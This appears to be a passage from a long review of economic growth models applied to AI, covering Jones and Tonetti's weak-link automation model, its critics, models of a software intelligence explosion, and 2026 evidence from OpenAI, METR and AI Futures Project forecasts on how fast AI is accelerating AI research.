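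Jones and Tonetti also draw evidence from computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. The decline supports an elasticity of substitution below one, but not any particular value. The data also end before most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

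### Two futures and the last few tasks

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their forecasts. Better machines raise output, part of the output pays for research, and research produces ideas that improve machines and let them take over more tasks. They set φ to −2, which assumes that ideas get harder to find at the rate estimated for the US economy.

The simulation in which growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 assumes that machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher in this simulation than if growth had stayed constant.

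The simulation in which income becomes infinite around 2060 uses the computer industry's gap of 9.5 percentage points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income stays finite only if some essential tasks always need people.

The acceleration in this faster simulation has not begun on schedule, since US labour productivity has grown by only about 2.3 percent a year since 2019. The simulation is better read as a forecast of the forty years after machines everywhere begin to improve the way computers do. If that began in 2030, the model would reach infinite income around 2070.

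Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation under three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. Growth explodes when machines do everything. If people keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. By then, machine work is so abundant that more of it adds nothing, so output can rise only as fast as people get better at the tasks they still do.

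The table shows why the last tasks matter so much. It applies the two formulas with an elasticity of 0.3 and assumes that machines are infinitely productive at all other tasks.

| Share of costs not yet automated | Output if nobody changes tasks | Output if all freed resources move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.3 times today's | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
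| 1% | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 0% | no limit | no limit |

Automating the first half of the economy less than triples output, even if everyone moves to other work without difficulty. Cutting the share not yet automated from 5 percent to 1 percent raises output another tenfold. A forecaster therefore needs to know much more about the hardest tasks than about the typical one, and past data contain very little about tasks that no machine has yet done. In the slower simulation, the three assumptions give almost identical paths for the next 75 years, so forecasters could not tell from output figures which one is right until long after they needed the forecast.

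If the human share shrinks toward zero, the outcome depends on a measure of feedback that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. If Φ is below one, long-run growth is Φ × n / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. In the slower simulation, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 percent, so growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, although this takes far more than a century. If Φ were 0.90, growth would reach only 9 percent. Nobody can measure Φ to within five percent, so the model can't show whether past trends lead to an explosion or to fast but steady growth.

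Jones also argues that weak links could cause harm from AI to come before the benefits. A large increase in output requires improving nearly every link, but an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one. None of the simulations includes that risk.

### How reliable the inputs are

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate their most important input, the share of tasks that machines had taken over in each decade. They asked it to list 100 or more tasks that had been essential in an industry for the whole period, such as attaching tyres, and then to estimate how far machines had automated each one. Their instructions for motor vehicles still include a request to consider "the fraction of farms", apparently left over from the version for agriculture.

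According to ChatGPT's answers, the automated share of private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so the share left to people fell from 67 to 19 percent, or by 1.7 percent a year. When Jones and Tonetti halved that rate, the gap between machines and people fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. With that smaller gap, the same calculation implies that freezing automation would remove at most 3 percent of TFP growth, instead of 87 percent.

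At half the rate, machines would still have done 64 percent of tasks in 2023. It is hard to be confident that the right figure is 81 and not 64, since the figure depends on how finely one divides work into tasks and how one counts partly automated ones. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates "the key 'weak link' in our results so far". They plan to repeat the queries many times, which will show whether the answers are consistent, but ChatGPT could give the same wrong answer every time. A better check would be to have historians estimate the shares for a few industries without seeing ChatGPT's figures.

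The model's results have also changed a lot between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, used an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gap between machines and people (points a year) | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
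| Extra income by 2060 | 19% | 13% |
| Feedback, Φ | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Long-run result if past trends continue | growth explodes | growth approaches 19% a year |

A loss of 134 percent would mean that TFP fell after 1950. The estimate for 2060 changed much less than the long-run result, which went from explosive growth to no explosion. This is a good reason to trust the model more for the next few decades than for the distant future. By contrast, growth in the faster simulation, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides from May, now reaches 13 percent by 2040, up from about 10.

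### Would AI break the pattern?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) says he thinks Jones and Tonetti's model is a reasonable account of past automation but includes little that is specific to AI. He points out that a new idea in the model improves machines at every task. In practice, automating a task that holds back the whole economy would be very valuable, so inventors would concentrate on it.

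Inventors respond to such incentives, as Cornwall's early high-pressure steam engines showed. But the historical automation rate already includes their effect, since firms have always had reason to automate expensive work. Nursing and childcare have been costly for decades and still need a lot of people. Coey's objection is therefore strongest if AI makes it much easier to direct research at a chosen problem.

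Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, a third input alongside people and ordinary machines. This would change the model less than it seems, because capital can already do any task at which it is productive enough, and a digital worker that can't rewire a building is no more useful for that task than any other machine. A stronger point is that AI may change parameters that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed. If it helps researchers find and combine earlier work, for example, φ should rise. This is the Lucas critique again, and only new data could address it. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it can't represent AI that mainly speeds up AI research. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

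Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts the model's structure but expects much faster automation. He predicts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He argues that the elasticity would then matter much less because people would no longer be the weak links.

If people's share of tasks kept falling at its historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, it would drop from 19 percent in 2023 to about 14 percent in 2040. To reach 1 percent by then, it would have to fall by an average of 17 percent a year, ten times as fast.

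McCluskey's main evidence is that AI can complete steadily longer tasks, especially on computers. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show a recent acceleration. McCluskey expects physical work to follow the same pattern, but it may not. In his May slides, Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a successful desert race in 2005. He also cites radiology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Both examples show that a machine can succeed at a task long before it replaces people, but they predate today's general-purpose systems, so they can't show how long the delay will be this time.

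Jones and Tonetti list caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten among the tasks likely to need people for several decades. McCluskey expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on. Electrical work would be a good test because it is common, physical and different in every building. If robots do a substantial share of it by the early 2030s at a lower cost than electricians, the historical automation rate will be a poor guide to future automation.

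### Weak links after human labour

Replacing every worker would still leave some weak links, because machines need energy, materials and space. McCluskey himself expects energy to limit growth after 2030. Models that predict infinite output usually omit such inputs, although the formula for weak links applies to these inputs as well as to labour. Suppose inputs that can't expand account for 10 percent of all costs. With unlimited machine labour, output could rise at most tenfold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, or 2.7-fold if it is 0.3.

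Such a limit could end explosive growth without preventing it from starting. A tenfold rise over eight years is growth of 33 percent a year, which is explosive by any common definition. The same rise over fifty years averages less than 5 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu rightly complain that people who mention physical limits seldom calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

Their estimates also leave out limits on the supply of computing. They calculated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. Billions of AI workers would need many more chips, factories and power stations, and the $15,000 cost per worker holds only if this extra demand does not raise the price of computing. A forecast of explosive growth should therefore include how quickly chip and electricity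 production can expand, and how the cost of an AI worker changes during that expansion.

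## Growth models applied to AI research itself

Chip factories and power stations take years to build, but AI companies can get more work out of the chips they have by improving their software. If AI systems did this software research themselves, each improvement would let the same chips do more research. Several economists have asked whether progress could then keep accelerating on fixed hardware, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion. They use equations from growth theory and treat AI research as the sector that grows.

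### From ideas to software efficiency

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how to adapt the idea production function. The stock of ideas, A, becomes software efficiency, meaning how much work AI systems of a given ability do per unit of computing. AI systems also replace the researchers. If they run on an amount of computing C, research input is

R = C × A

When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With this R, the growth equation becomes

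growth rate of efficiency = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − (1 − φ))

Since C is fixed, growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than 1 − φ, or

r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

The returns to software research are measured by r, which is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles each time research input doubles. If r is above one, doubling research input more than doubles efficiency, which is more than enough to double research input again. Yudkowsky described this feedback in words in 2008, and the equation expresses it as a number that people can try to measure.

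The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. In both, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time it takes if r = 1.25 | Time it takes if r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 0.87 years | 1.19 years |
| Fifth | 0.57 years | 2 years |
| Tenth | 0.29 years | 4.8 years |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 24.6 years |

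In the first case, efficiency reaches infinity after 7.7 years (a Type II explosion). In the second, progress continues but keeps slowing down. The second doubling takes only about four months longer in the second case than in the first, so the two would be hard to tell apart from early data.

How fast an explosion develops also depends on λ. If AI researchers duplicate so much work that λ is 0.5, and r stays at 1.25, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before, rather than 13 percent less.

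Estimates from other fields differ too much to help in choosing r. The estimate of φ for the whole US economy, −2, gives an r of one third, while Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply an r of about 5.

### Estimates of the returns

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r from chess programs in 2024. In 2025, Eth and Davidson compared several fields, Davidson and Houlden used computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill used both vision and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents these results alongside a new estimate.

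| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

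Most of the ranges include values on both sides of one, so these studies can't show whether an explosion would happen.

Tadepalli's estimate is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input, 0.92 over 0.86 (both continuous annual rates). The efficiency rate pools four estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed result has fallen. The most relevant one, 1.17, comes from the prices of a small set of open models that reached the same score on a test of graduate-level science between April 2024 and November 2025. Two others are 0.99, from 231 language models, and 0.92, from image recognition.

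The fourth estimate is only 0.09. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from changes that help more as the amount of computing grows, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. Used alone, the highest of the four estimates gives an r of 1.36 and the lowest gives 0.10.

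The second number is even cruder, because it measures only the growth in staff at leading AI companies since late 2022 and leaves out other research inputs. If computing for experiments counted for half of research input and grew fourfold a year, research input would have grown at a rate of 1.12 and r would be 0.82, so the model would predict a slowdown instead of an explosion.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

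Researchers also need computing to test their ideas, and fixed hardware limits how much they can get. The result then depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. With equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited number of AI researchers can only double total research input, just as unlimited capital could only double output. With an elasticity of 0.9, research input can rise 512-fold, which might be enough for a very large burst of progress even though experiments eventually limit it. With an elasticity of one or more, research input can grow without limit.

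More thinking can save some computing. Researchers can choose experiments more carefully, try ideas on small models first, stop failing runs early, and write more efficient software to reduce the computing each experiment needs. But Gundlach and colleagues' result weakens this argument, because small experiments will miss many important innovations if most of them show their full benefit only at large scale.

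In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing from data on four AI companies. When they counted all research computing alike, the two appeared easy to substitute for each other. When they used the same data but allowed for the growing size of the models that researchers have to test, the two appeared to be strong complements.

### Davidson's model of 2023 and GATE

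In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. The main input is effective compute, which is the computing used to train an AI system multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson guessed that training an AI to do every task would take about 10^36 calculations with 2020 software, and that training one to do 20 percent of them would take about one ten-thousandth as many.

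Three feedback loops speed up the transition. More capable AI attracts more investment in chips, does part of the research on chips, and does part of the research on software. Davidson's median estimate was that the transition would take about three years.

That answer depends heavily on the factor of 10,000, which nobody has measured. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years and a 100-fold increase would take two. The training requirement is even less certain, though it affects when the transition starts more than how long it lasts.

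In 2025, the research group Epoch AI published GATE, a model of the whole economy that includes effective compute. Society divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on chips and software. Compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the rest runs the AI workers. Higher output then pays for more of all four. In the default runs, explosive growth begins before AI can do every task, and the best policy is to invest far more in AI than anyone does now.

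GATE assumes that investors know how their investments will turn out, which makes the investment boom come too early. It also sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. Tadepalli notes that models of this kind base the figure on substitution between capital and labour, which Jones and Tonetti consider only an upper limit on substitution between tasks. If machines became infinitely productive at half of all tasks and all workers moved to the other half, output would rise 5.9-fold at an elasticity of 0.61 but 2.7-fold at Jones and Tonetti's figure of 0.3.

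### Several sectors at once

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek's *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) treats AI as one sector in a network, where progress in one sector helps research in others. In a simplified version with two sectors, AI systems do the research on both software and chips. If the returns to research are 0.8 for software and 0.4 for chips, doubling the research input doubles software efficiency 0.8 times and the chips' computing power 0.4 times. Together these gains double the AI workforce 1.2 times, so progress accelerates, although neither sector could sustain the acceleration alone.

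With Bloom and colleagues' figure of about 5 for chips, the total is far above one whatever the returns to software are, so including chips strengthens the argument for an eventual explosion. But the explosion would be much slower, because better chips help only after someone has built them.

### The time around the loop

Ord objects that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous. AI research goes in steps, because a company has to train a new system before that system can help design its successor. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time, and proves that AI can reach infinite ability by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough for the total length of all the steps to be finite.

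If the first generation of AI systems took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many generations would fit into two years, like the doublings in a Type II explosion. But if training can never take less than 3 months, only four generations fit into that time, and ability is still finite at the end of it, however much each generation adds.

Ord thinks a floor of this kind is likely. Growth would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, then settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally slow as the technology approaches its limits. This could still be dangerous, because research running ten times as fast would make a decade of progress every year.

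Ord's argument is a good reason to ignore the infinities in these models, but it is less relevant to predicting the next few years. Until the floor matters, a continuous equation and one with discrete steps can give almost the same path. The argument also affects how to interpret measurements of r. Because returns can change later, a value above one in some period does not prove that an explosion is under way, nor does a value below one rule it out.

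### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

All the models that rely on one measure of research input have another weakness. If A measures only how many AI researchers the chips can run, the model implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In Tadepalli's example, this would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

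Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, as Aghion and colleagues did for the economy, and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much of those tasks AI gets done per unit of computing. Neither kind of progress can sustain an explosion alone:

- With efficiency alone, the tasks left to people become weak links and hold everything back.
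- With capability alone, the same chips have to cover more tasks. If they can do the work of 1,000 researchers and the company employs 1,000 people, capacity can't exceed that of 2,000 people.

An explosion requires both of these returns to be above one:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability return = rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

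Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The efficiency return is the r of 1.07 in the table of estimates.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the second return, the capability return, from time horizons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of 96 test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work people still do. Tadepalli counts only the 46 percent of the trend that comes from better software, which gives a capability return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

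Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above one in 49 percent of the draws, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen. The model also omits the need for computing to run experiments, which would lower the chance of an explosion, and the possibility of AI with better research judgment than any person, which could raise it.

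The capability return may be lower than 3.45. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The share that Claude did not lead fell by about a quarter in those six months, whereas Tadepalli's figures imply that people's share of tasks falls by more than 70 percent in the same time. Putting Anthropic's rate into the formula gives a capability return of about 0.8. This is probably too low, because companies adopt AI with a delay and leading a task under supervision differs from being able to do it. Even so, efficiency may not be the only constraint.

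### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) reports how the company's researchers use AI agents. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

These success rates are evidence about the capability return. Fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's figures gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. It doubled roughly every five months, close to the pace Tadepalli assumed. But The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

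Success also varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 percent of tasks that involved inference code, the software that runs finished models. This fits poorly with Tadepalli's method, which assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Better inference code is one of the most direct ways to make AI cheaper to run, so the agents were weak at work that is particularly important for the efficiency return.

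Other figures relate to research input. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, but running time doesn't measure useful work. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team for three months' access to the best agents. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. With λ at 0.5, that would speed up progress by only 30 percent, even if experiments were never a bottleneck.

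OpenAI's data do not settle the dispute over experiments. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but The Rundown AI notes that the company also had more computing power. The success rates do not directly measure r, the returns to software research.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published a scenario called *AI 2027* in which AI takes over AI research during that year. Its later forecasts have moved both ways:

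- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75 percent.
- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
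- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the dates only slightly.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that they all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI.

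The November change came mostly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of this.

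METR's estimate is mainly evidence of how much AI adds to research input today. If λ is 0.5, progress 1.7 times as fast requires 2.9 times the research input, so the estimate implies a far larger contribution from AI than OpenAI's survey does. But it provides little evidence about r. Extra research input speeds up the next year of progress by the same amount whether r is 1.25 or 0.8, and the two cases diverge only after several doublings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The parameter r is meant to capture whether it compounds on fixed hardware.

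The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A near doubling can also have other causes. Epoch AI found that its index of AI capabilities began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that models trained to reason step by step appeared. METR's baseline period began just before then, so the acceleration it found is in addition to most of the earlier one, but another new training method could have caused part of it.

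METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This is evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments already limits research. It is weak evidence about what would happen if hardware were fixed, because Anthropic's supply of computing was still growing. Outsiders also can't fully check this finding, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

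Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste (the skill of choosing what to try) gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on automated work give late 2027, and staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028. The date based on staff estimates is the least reliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a similar staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

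The earliest date, February 2027, comes from Lifland and colleagues' full model after they discarded every run that did not match an acceleration of 1.7. Only a small minority of runs remained, so the date depends on the model's least typical settings. When they also required the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. The model gave today's situation a chance of under 4 percent, so its structure may be wrong as well as its settings, and they could not determine which.

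Their forecast has a date, which makes it easier to test than most predictions of explosive growth. It is harder to check whether an AI meets the definition of a superhuman researcher, because no company will dismiss its researchers to find out. AI companies could test the returns to software research more directly by publishing quarterly figures for the computing needed to reach a fixed score, their staff, the work their agents complete and the computing they use for experiments. If efficiency keeps doubling faster than research input as AI does more of the work, the case that r is above one becomes much stronger.
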